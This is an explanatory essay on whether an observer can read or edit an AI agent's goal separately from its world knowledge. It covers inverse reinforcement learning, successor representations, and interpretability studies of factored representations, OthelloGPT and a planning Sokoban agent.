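If the observer wrongly believes that moving right from cell 3 leaves the agent in cell 3, the formula gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the agent seems to get a reward for moving right there. This mistake is hard to notice because an agent that really stayed in cell 3 and earned 0.09 on every move would collect a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which matches the value in the table.

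The agent can also have the false belief. If it thinks that moving right from cell 3 leaves it in place, it sees no route from cells 1 to 3 to the exit and values every action in those cells at zero. An observer who uses the true layout calculates a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9 for moving right from cell 3, and concludes that the agent strongly dislikes that move. To recover the goal, the observer needs the transitions on which the agent based its values, even if they are false.

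The inferred reward also depends on the discount the observer assumes. An observer who assumes that the agent doesn't discount future rewards infers a reward of −0.1 for moving right from cell 3 and −0.09 from cell 2, and so mistakes the agent's impatience for a dislike of moving.

*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) reverses the calculation. If the observer knows the reward and the discount, and each action has one definite result, the observer can work out from the table where each action leads. Moving right from cell 3, for example, must lead to a cell with a value of (0.9 − 0) / 0.9 = 1, and only cell 4 has that value. This works as long as no two cells have the same value and the table is accurate enough. In the corridor, it would still work with errors of up to about 0.019. In a grid, many squares are equally far from the exit and so have the same value.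 Adamczyk's remedy is to use tables for several rewards, since two squares with the same value in one table may have different values in another.

The observer has to know either the goal or the world to learn the other, as with the single optimal policy that Harwood and colleagues studied. Each of the eight actions could lead to any of five cells, so there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible layouts. For each layout, the formula gives a reward that makes the table optimal. An observer would need another reason to prefer the true layout, such as that it gives a simple reward or that its moves lead to neighbouring cells.

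In practice, observed transitions can replace a transition model. *IQ-Learn* (2021) learns action values from demonstrations and recovers rewards from pairs of current and next states. When summed over whole episodes, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true totals. However, a total can be right even if the method credits the reward to the wrong steps.

Factoring helps only after the subtraction, when the observer looks for a pattern in the recovered rewards. In the twenty-variable world, an observer who suspects that the rewards depend only on variable 7 could test this on a modest sample of states, even if the agent's own table is atomic.

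### When only the policy remains

An agent that stores only its policy has discarded the numbers. In the corridor, its policy is "go right" in every cell. This fits both the goal "reach cell 5" and the goal "move right", and knowing the layout doesn't help to choose between them.

For the second goal, the agent gets a small penalty for every move to the left and no other reward. This makes "go right" the best policy everywhere, and cell 5 plays no special part in the reward. If the agent instead earned a fixed reward for every move to the right, it would do best to step back and forth forever, since entering cell 5 ends the episode.

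This is a more specific ambiguity than the general one between goals and planning, because it remains even if the observer knows that the agent plans well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out exactly how large it is for noisily rational agents. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state. The reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

leads to the same behaviour as r, where γ is the discount and E averages over possible next states. For a known discount and known transitions, the converse also holds, so two rewards that produce the same behaviour can differ only in this way. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow it down. In the corridor, setting Φ to minus the value of each cell turns the reward for reaching cell 5 into pure penalties for moving left, from 0.073 in cell 1 to 0.19 in cell 4.

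Such an agent's choices show how much better one action is than another in the same state. In Kang's model, an agent that moves right 80% of the time and left 20% of the time values moving right ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more than moving left. But an observer can't tell how much of that difference comes from immediate reward and how much from future value.

Economists solve this problem by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance that Kang describes, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. In the corridor, this assumption is enough if the observer knows the gaps between the two actions and that moving left earns nothing. The gap in cell 1 is 0.0729, so the cell's value V satisfies V = 0.9V + 0.0729, which gives V = 0.729. The value of cell 2 is then 0.9 × 0.729 plus its own gap of 0.1539, or 0.81. Repeating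 this step for the remaining cells fills in the whole table, and the subtraction from before recovers the reward. But if the agent always moves right, the observer also can't learn the gaps from its behavior, so even this assumption isn't enough.

One way around the problem is to use a state whose value is known. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) calibrates its values using an absorbing state, where nothing more can happen and the value is zero. It then subtracts the discounted next value from each action value.

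A goal can remain ambiguous even when the observer knows the transitions perfectly, as with a language model, where the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that a model's logits, the scores it converts into next-token probabilities, are the best action values for a certain inverse reinforcement learning problem. A reward can then be calculated from them by subtraction. The proof assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts, so the reward explains why people wrote that text, which may not be what the model pursues as an agent. Kang's ambiguity also applies, because adding the same number to every logit at one point in a text changes the recovered reward without changing the probabilities, and ordinary next-token training doesn't determine that number.

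The distinction between "reach cell 5" and "move right" matters only when the corridor changes. If someone extends it to seven cells and leaves the reward in cell 5, an agent with the rule "go right" will reach the reward and walk past it. The same problem arises in a trained network, the maze agent that heads for the top-right corner, where its cheese used to be.

### A separate goal without separate variables

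If merging the goal with world knowledge causes these problems, an obvious remedy is to store them apart. An agent can do that with purely atomic states. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes each state by the states that are likely to follow it. The agent keeps a matrix M, whose entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then

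V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′)

where w(s′) is the reward for entering s′. The usual definition also counts the current state as a visit. Counting from the next one fits the corridor, where the reward is for entering a cell.

For the policy "go right", the row of M for cell 1 is 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The list of rewards w is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their dot product is 0.729, as before. The goal is now in w, and the observer can read it there without knowing the layout of the corridor.

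Reading the reward from w is reliable only if M is accurate. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, point out that an agent can learn w by training it to predict long-run value, even while M is still wrong. The weights then partly compensate for the errors in M, so they no longer represent the reward alone.

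When the goal changes, an agent that stores M can just as easily recompute the values of its old policy. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals might handle several kinds of reward, derives the formula by regrouping the terms of the value function. It concludes that the agent can trivially recompute the correct values after any change in reward. These values are correct only for the old policy, which may be a bad one for the new goal.

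Suppose an engineer moves the 1 in w from cell 5 to cell 1. The old policy never enters cell 1, so that column of M is all zeros and every cell now has a value of zero. If the agent looks one move ahead, it will step left from cell 2, because the reward is in the next cell. In cells 3 and 4, both directions have a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to turn round. Moving the 1 to cell 4 instead would work from cells 1 to 3, because the old policy already passed through cell 4.

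Russek and colleagues simulated both outcomes in mazes. An agent that first explored at random, and only then learned where a reward was, immediately took the shortest path to it. But an agent that had already learned a route to one reward still headed for it after they added a larger reward elsewhere. The first result also holds in the corridor. A random walker does visit cell 1, so after the edit the values rise towards it, from about 0.61 in cell 4 to 1.36 in cell 3 and 2.41 in cell 2, counting every move that ends in cell 1.

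World knowledge is hard to edit in this format too. When a barrier blocked the usual route, the agent corrected only the row of M for the place next to the barrier. The rows for places further back still predicted that it would get through, so the agent walked up to the barrier instead of taking a detour.

An agent can repair M by repeatedly working out a new policy and updating M to match. In the corridor, the first round reverses the agent's direction in cell 2, the second in cell 3 and the third in cell 4. In the maze with two rewards, Russek and colleagues let the agent replay 10,000 remembered moves and update its predictions after each one, and it then went to the larger reward. Editing the goal therefore takes more than changing a few numbers, but it works if the agent also gets time to replan.

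Another approach is to store several policies. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps predictions for a number of earlier tasks and lets the agent choose the action that looks best under any of them. With predictions for both "always go left" and "always go right", the corridor agent could reach any cell an engineer chose. This works only if the agent has stored the right policies. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that predictions learned for one best policy don't carry over to another, and can only serve as a starting point for finding it.

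A third option is to calculate M for a neutral policy and never change it. But averaging over random choices can make the better option look worse. If one door leads to rooms worth 10 and 0, and another leads to two rooms worth 6, a random walker expects 5 from the first door and 6 from the second. The first door is better, though, because the agent can choose the room worth 10. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) replaces the plain average with a soft maximum, which gives about 9.3 for the first door and 6 for the second. The agent incurs a small penalty for departing from its default policy, but its map stays useful when the goal changes. In simulated decision trees with seven levels of choices and random costs, its average costs were close to the lowest possible. The method needs a set of end states where the goals lie,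 so it doesn't work for every goal.

Factoring saves space here. A full matrix M for the twenty-variable world would have over a trillion entries. Successor features replace visits to states with running totals of chosen features, such as whether each variable is on. The goal then takes only twenty weights, and rewarding "variable 7 is on" means setting one of them. However, no set of twenty weights can express "an even number of variables are on", which a list with one entry per atomic state could. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* reports that methods of this family can come close to the performance of ordinary training on new tasks without further learning, so a separate goal of this kind is practical in settings well beyond toy corridors.

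### A planner that never stores its beliefs

Alex Flint's 2022 comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes an agent whose goal is harder to separate from its world knowledge. The agent starts with a plan, then repeatedly samples several possible world models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models that score higher. Over many rounds, the plan should converge on the one that an agent with explicit beliefs would have chosen. Yet the agent never stores a best guess about the world or a record of how likely each possibility is.

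Suppose the corridor agent doesn't know which end has the exit, but its evidence fits the right-hand end three times as well as the left. In each round, models with the exit on the right push the plan towards "go right" three times as hard as the others push it towards "go left", so the plan settles on "go right". The agent's memory contains only the current plan and the latest samples, with no stored belief that the exit is 75% likely to be on the right.

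This is a good counterexample to the idea that a capable planner must store a world model, but it is a weaker one for goals. To adjust the plan, the agent needs some way to tell whether a plan does well in a sampled model, and that test is the goal. The test is still a separate part of the program, so an engineer could replace it and run the process again. An observer could also reconstruct the agent's beliefs by recording the samples and their scores over many rounds. Flint suspected that he could entangle the parts further, but he didn't give a construction that also hides the goal.

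He also conceded that his agent would generally need more computation than one with explicit beliefs. He said it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning, but nobody in the discussion offered a proof either way. The claim seems plausible for an agent that makes many plans in the same world, because it could work out its beliefs once and reuse them, but the saving is less obvious for an agent that makes only one plan.

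The designs differ in what an observer can read from each and what an engineer can change:

| Design | Reading the goal | Reading the world knowledge | Editing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored model with a goal input | Directly, once the observer knows the input's format | Variable by variable | Any goal the input accepts, after which the agent replans |
| Successor representation | Directly from the reward weights, if M is accurate | Long-run visits under the old policy | Easy to enter, but reliable only near the old policy until the agent updates M |
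| Value table | By subtraction, given the transitions and the discount | Next states, given the reward, if no two states have the same value | Requires recalculating the table |
| Bare policy | Only as a family of rewards that all fit | Which action is best in each state | No goal to edit, so the engineer has to change actions one by one |
| Entangled planner | From the test that scores plans | Only by adding up many samples | Replace the test and run the planner again |

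## Do trained networks separate the world into variables?

Engineers can choose how a hand-built agent stores its knowledge, but in a trained agent the learning algorithm determines the format, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. This is easiest when they already know which variables underlie the data, so much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as predicting streams of symbols, drawing a single picture or following the moves of a board game.

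### Five processes in one stream of tokens

Suppose a hidden process is always in one of three states, and each symbol it produces is a clue to its current state. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network has to track how likely each state is. This takes two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1. Two such processes have 3 × 3 = 9 combined states. A joint representation needs eight numbers to cover them, while a factored one needs two for each process, or four in total. For N processes with d₁ to d_N dimensions, the totals are

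joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

Each extra three-state process roughly triples how many numbers the joint form needs, but adds only two to the factored form. Ten processes would need 59,048 numbers in the joint form and 20 in the factored form. Shai and colleagues expect this difference to put extreme pressure on the largest models to factor, because their training data depend on so many things at once.

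The factored form loses nothing if the network can recover the probability of any combination by multiplication:

P(s₁, s₂ | tokens so far) = P(s₁ | tokens so far) × P(s₂ | tokens so far)

Shai and colleagues prove that if this equation holds at the start, it continues to hold as long as the processes are "conditionally independent", meaning that after each token, the network can update its beliefs about one process without using its beliefs about the others. The processes can still affect each other, but only through outputs that the tokens reveal. The equation also holds for an agent that can see its whole grid, because the agent is certain of its position and of whether it has the key. Multiplying probabilities that are all 0 or 1 gives the correct joint probability, even if the two facts usually go together.

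In the main experiment, five processes ran in parallel. At every step, three of them each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The experimenters gave each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations its own token, and a small transformer learned to predict the next token. Nothing in the data indicated that token 347, for example, stood for five symbols.

Shai and colleagues measured how many dimensions the network used by counting the directions that account for 95% of the variation in its activations. The joint form has 242 dimensions, but many vary so little that about 135 would be enough to reach 95%. The factored form would need all 10 of its dimensions. The count was about 100 before training and 11 after it. This network had only 120 dimensions, so it couldn't have held the complete joint form. Networks with 480 dimensions could have held it, but they also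 used the factored form.

Probes alone could not have shown this, because a linear probe can also read each process from a joint representation. The number of dimensions distinguishes a factored representation from a joint one.

To locate the subspace for each process, the experimenters varied that process's symbols and held the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12, so they were close to right angles but overlapped slightly. The separation was already present in the embedding, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers before any other calculation. The trained table varied in about 12 directions, and encoding the five symbols separately would take exactly 12, with two for each set of three symbols and three for each set of four.

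Subspaces at right angles would be weaker evidence of separate variables if nobody knew the true processes. *Orthogonal JEPA* (2026), which trains world models to keep their parts at right angles, cautions that this geometry doesn't by itself make the parts statistically independent or causally separate. Shai and colleagues could check each subspace against a process they had built, but an engineer examining an unfamiliar agent has no known processes to check against.

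Levinson (2026) got a less clear result from a similar experiment in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. He trained a small transformer on five processes of the same two types and plotted the main directions of variation in its activations. Every plot that clearly showed one process also showed at least one other, and he concludes that the processes share directions. But the main directions of variation can blend two processes that have separate subspaces if both vary by similar amounts. Varying one process at a time is a better test of whether the subspaces overlap.

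### When factoring costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues also tested whether networks would factor when doing so made their predictions worse. The researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, without marking which. This links the five processes, because each token is informative about either all of them or none of them.

A simpler case shows why the link matters. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it has the key and, independently, a 50% chance that the door is open. It then gets a message that both are true. Half of all messages are accurate, and the other half are picked at random from the four possible combinations. The probability that both facts are true is now 62.5%, and each of the other three combinations has a 12.5% probability. Each fact alone has a probability of 75%. An agent that stored only those two numbers would multiply them and get 56%, which is too low. If it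 then saw that the door was open, it should become 83% confident that it has the key, but its stored number for the key would stay at 75%.

The experimenters tried noise levels from zero to 50%. At every level, the networks settled into about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps and used more only later. With up to 5% noise, they had barely departed from the factored form by the end of training. With more noise, they used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy, but even at 50% the final pattern looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

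Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. Another possible explanation is that networks first learn whatever improves their predictions fastest. Tracking each process separately captures much of the information in the tokens, and the links between processes may add only a correction. An experiment in which those links carried most of the information would help decide between the two explanations.

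Recurrent networks, the type that includes LSTMs, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In a basic recurrent network with 32 dimensions, 10 directions captured 95% of the variation, matching the factored prediction. With 64 dimensions, it took about 16. LSTM activations spread across more directions at even smaller sizes. But a recurrent network with 256 dimensions, enough for the whole joint form, still ended up much closer to the factored form. Linear probes could read all five processes in every recurrent network.

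These networks only predict and have no goal. A good predictor needs to track all five processes because each affects the next token. An agent whose reward depended on only one process might have no use for the other four, in which case training would not push it to give them separate subspaces. It could still have a separate variable for its own goal, which is all the weak form of the claim requires.

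### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns its colour. The complete picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each hidden neuron's activations as a picture to see what that neuron contributes.

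One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that had drawn the chosen pictures. The researchers rearranged this network, which draws a skull, into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layered design, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to match the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks' pictures look identical.

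The networks are very different inside. The evolved one has left–right symmetry from its early layers onwards, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained one becomes symmetric only in its final layer, and the neurons before it show a patchwork of patterns that mostly don't resemble parts of a skull. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast between two networks that draw a butterfly.

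Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights control a recognisable feature, such as how far the mouth opens or whether an eye winks. Changes to the trained network nearly always distorted the skull in ways that had no clear meaning. The researchers chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but they also released the complete set.

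The trained network might still have had tidy features, each spread over many neurons and so not visible in any single one. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the main directions of variation and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The disorder remained, and the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, so distributed representation alone does not explain the result.

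Training a network on one picture does little to make it separate the picture's parts, though. The mouth never opens or closes in the training data, so a separate control for it wouldn't help the network. The evolved skull descended from a long line of other pictures, in which symmetry appeared before anything like a face did, and later pictures built on that symmetry. In Shai and colleagues' data, the processes kept taking on new combinations of states, and a network that tracked them separately could handle all the combinations. The two results are compatible if networks separate variables mainly when those variables change separately in training.

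This matters for goals because things that could occur separately later, like the button and the lamp, often occur together throughout training. An agent could have a single representation for both, even if it cleanly represents everything that varied independently.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same disorder, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These failures suggest that the models used different methods for different objects. But GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, and its answers don't show whether it had learned a single method of adding or just more special cases. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify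 a fractured representation, but expect the problem to persist wherever data are scarce.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can reach solutions built from reusable parts in small picture-drawing networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. The study left out transformers because nobody has a clear account of what such a solution would look like in one.

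### How an Othello network represents the board

Othello is a useful test because a list of moves determines the whole board without describing it. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a single move can change squares all over the board.

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters. Like the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested, it learned from 20 million lists of moves and nearly always predicts a legal move. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that it does this without ever receiving the rules. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the games consisted of random legal moves, so predicting them did not require learning to win.

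In 2023, Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who developed the network, trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes worked, but the representation appeared to be non-linear, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts. The researchers also edited the activations until the probes read a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on that board, so it was evidently using the information the probes had found.

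Later that year, other researchers relabelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and showed that linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine the "mine" or "yours" label with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum of the two can't do that. The goal about variable 7 likewise became harder to check when we described the twenty-variable world differently.

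So the network had a simple variable for each square, but the researchers had been looking for a different one. A search for goals could fail in the same way. If an agent pursued "more of my discs", a linear probe for "more black discs" might find nothing, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the agent had no such goal.

### A clean variable computed by many local rules

The network still has to compute the state of the board from the moves. Researchers who traced this calculation in 2024 concluded that it was probably a large collection of local rules, although they couldn't exclude the possibility that a general procedure was also running. Kumar and colleagues quote one rule as typical. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The neuron that implements this rule does not respond to the same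 pattern elsewhere on the board.

The rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not whose discs are there, so it sometimes shifts the record toward the wrong answer. Other rules correct this in later layers. A square's record often switches back and forth in the early layers and is mostly settled by about the fifth.

The step from the board to legal moves looks similar. The same researchers found 610 neurons that each detected almost perfectly the board patterns that make a particular move legal. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers typically lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that several neurons contribute to each prediction.

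A clean variable can therefore come from a messy calculation. Suppose a dozen rules affect how the network classifies square D4. Each rule adds a little to the same direction in the activations, and the total determines whether the network treats the square as "mine" or "yours". Later layers can use that total without information about which rules contributed.

Kumar and colleagues cite OthelloGPT as an example of fractured representation. That fairly describes how the network calculates the board, but the result is unified, since a single direction represents the owner of D4 whichever rules the network used to calculate it. Shai and colleagues measured the results of a network's calculations, while changing individual weights mostly tests how the calculations work, so both groups could be right about the same network.

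This difference determines what an engineer can easily change. Making the network treat D4 as "mine" takes one edit to the record, preferably in a layer late enough that the early rules can't undo it. Changing how the game works, for example so that diagonal lines no longer count, would require finding and editing rules for every part of the board. The record also depends on the rules, which together might produce the wrong answer on a type of board that never came up in training. An agent whose goal referred to D4 would then pursue the wrong thing.

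Local rules may also be the best method available to a transformer. A person would update the board after each move and use the result to work out the effect of the next one. OthelloGPT finishes computing the board only in its later layers, and the early layers can't use that result when they process the next move. They have to start from clues that are usually right, and later layers correct the mistakes. So the collection of rules may reflect the limits of the architecture more than a failure to learn the game.

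### Variables in language models

Language models are harder to test because nobody can list all the variables that influence ordinary text. One solution is to add a known variable. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had an existing language model write 400,000 short documents while he nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at each token. He ordered the directions in a ring, and the active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text without giving it any information about the nudges.

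A linear probe on this network's activations identified the active direction 58% of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated would be right 76% of the time. The network also arranged the eight directions internally in the order of the ring, which fit its activations better than any other of the 2,520 possible orders. So a network can learn one hidden variable among everything else that affects natural-looking text. But the experiment had only one known variable, so it can't show whether the network would represent two separately.

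Levinson searched for hidden variables in an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, without planting any. He looked for groups of features that together seemed to track a mixture of several alternatives, and found 13 candidates. In five, the mixture predicted the model's next token better than any single feature did. Editing the mixture seemed to change the text as expected in only one of those five. That group appeared to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. It scored 0.42 in the editing test, but a random group of features scored 0.36, so this is preliminary evidence at best.

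*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) reports the most direct test of factoring. The researchers gave ten existing models documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. The models had learned from ordinary text, with neither variable deliberately built into their training. At the end of each sentence, the researchers used probes to try to read from the models' activations how many sentences had passed since the last change of language and since the last change of topic. They then removed the plane in the activations most closely associated with one of these counts, retrained the probes and tried again. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, because each count had three possible values.

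| Timer | Nothing removed | Its own plane removed | The other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Topic | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Removing the language timer's plane destroyed most of the information about the language, and removing the topic timer's plane destroyed over half of the much weaker information about the topic. Removing the other timer's plane had almost no effect in either case. This is strong evidence that the models keep the two timers largely separate.

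The two timers' planes aren't completely separate. They met at an average angle of 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated planes in the same space. Part of the overlap seems to come from a general record of how recently something changed, which both timers share. The separation also weakened slightly as the researchers allowed longer gaps between changes. With 51 possible values instead of three, removing one timer's plane also removed about 5% of the other's signal, up from 0.15%. Model size made no consistent difference between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, but the largest models in use today are much bigger.

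The researchers then shifted the activations within a timer's plane. The probe's reading changed to the intended value 94% of the time, and a shift half as large left the other timer's reading unchanged in 93% of cases. If the models used this record to predict which language came next, editing the language timer should also have changed their predictions. The predictions did depend on the schedule of language changes, but the edit had no consistent effect on them. The measured effect was higher than that of an equally large edit to the topic timer in five models and lower in the other five.

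The models may still use the record. Zhang and Marin-Llobet tested the effect on predictions for only one change of value, in one layer and at one token, and a model could get the same information from earlier sentences or another layer. But an engineer who judged the edit by the probe alone would have thought it had worked.

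## Plans inside game-playing agents

A network that plays a difficult game might benefit from a plan, unlike one that only predicts sequences or draws pictures. Much of the evidence comes from two game-playing networks, one that pushes boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban and one that chooses moves in chess. Nobody built a planner into either network, so any plan inside them must have come from training.

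### A Sokoban agent with a board-shaped memory

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. It therefore helps to work out a route before moving.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent in 2019 and called it a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game. Its network has three layers, and each layer's memory has the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers at every square. Each of these 32 numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. To update a square, a layer mainly combines numbers from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The three layers run three times before each move.

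Guez and colleagues found that the agent solved more levels if it had to wait a few steps before its first move. That suggests planning, but complicated habits could have the same effect. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside the network for better evidence. For every square, they asked from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They got the correct answers by watching the agent play the rest of the level, so they didn't have to assume anything about its goal.

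They trained linear probes to answer these questions from the 32 numbers at a single square. The probes did far better than ones that read the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to answer the questions. Letting the probes also read the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The agent therefore stores its plans for a square at the matching position in its memory.

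Bush and colleagues partly assumed that the network represents information square by square. They studied single squares because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, and because the network's memory has a position for each square. But their comparison with wider probes did test this assumption, since the network could have spread the information over several positions.

### Watching a plan grow, then changing it

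The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the agent starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, and the arrows then shift to a longer one.

Bush and colleagues tested whether waiting time helps the agent extend these paths. They built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to solve that many when it was 14 squares long. This is good evidence of planning, because extending a path back from the end of a corridor takes longer when the corridor is longer.

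To change a plan, the researchers used the directions in the network's activations that the probes had learned. They added the direction for "never" to the squares on a short route, and the direction for a move such as "down" to the start of a longer one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box:

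| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between sets, but the learned directions clearly did better, so the agent evidently uses the information that the probes read. These edits don't retarget the agent, however, because it still puts every box on a target and changes only how it does so.

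### Harder levels and purposeful pacing

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and ran similar tests on standard difficult levels. Their probe for box directions scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

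Changing the agent's behaviour was harder on these levels. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box stuck. Edits tended to fail when they would have made the level unsolvable. Something else in the network may have overridden them, but the researchers also suggest that editing only one square left contradictory information on the others.

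In the same study, researchers used a probe to try to read which target the agent would fill next, which is closer to a goal than a direction is. The probe scored only 54.3, and edits based on it worked 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% by the more generous count. So the researchers could read and change the agent's route much more easily than its choice of target.

Making the agent wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent also gave itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. At the start of these circles, its plan had an F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at similar moments in other levels, and it then improved faster than usual. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

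The agent was probably still working out what to do while it circled, but an observer who saw only its moves might conclude that it had no clear aim. A behavioural measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness could lead to the same mistake if its only input were where the boxes end up.

### Channels that carry paths

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the network and found that 59 carry planned paths. For example, one channel might be active on every square where a box will move right, and another on every square where a box will move down.

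They checked this by erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, which reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

The researchers also saw how the network's weights build a path. Suppose a box is in column 2 and a target is in column 5 of the same row. The box has to move right from columns 2, 3 and 4. The "box moves right" channel first becomes active near the box and just left of the target. One set of weights then extends this activity to the right from the box, and another extends it to the left from the target, until the two meet.

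Walls add negative values to the channels. If a path runs into a wall, the same weights spread the negative value back along the path and erase the path, so a different route can replace it. When two routes are equally good, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only one stays active. These weights are part of a world model, because they encode which square each move leads to and which moves are impossible. Movement and walls also contribute separately, as constraint relaxation requires, but these experiments don't show the agent dropping one rule to guide its planning.

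The agent has one rule for moving right that works across the whole board, unlike the Othello network, which has many local rules. But the architecture guarantees much of this by applying the same weights to every square, so training had to discover the rule only once. The researchers later made these weights 1.4 times as strong, which stabilised longer paths and let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 ones.

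Reading channels directly also gave better control than using probes. Edits to the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. For box movement, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. An engineer relying on an accurate probe can therefore still edit some of the wrong channels.

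### A preference with no variable of its own

The agent prefers short routes because its training rewarded them. The network selects a short route because the route's two ends meet sooner, which lets it suppress a longer route before that one is complete. The path channels don't contain a number that represents the length of each route. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of how routes suppress each other to make the agent take the longer of two paths. A separate output of the network estimates future reward and probably does depend on the length of the plan, but it doesn't select the route.

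So part of what the agent pursues exists only in the timing of its planning process. A search for separate variables would miss it, even though the plan is easy to read and the agent's memory is divided into squares.

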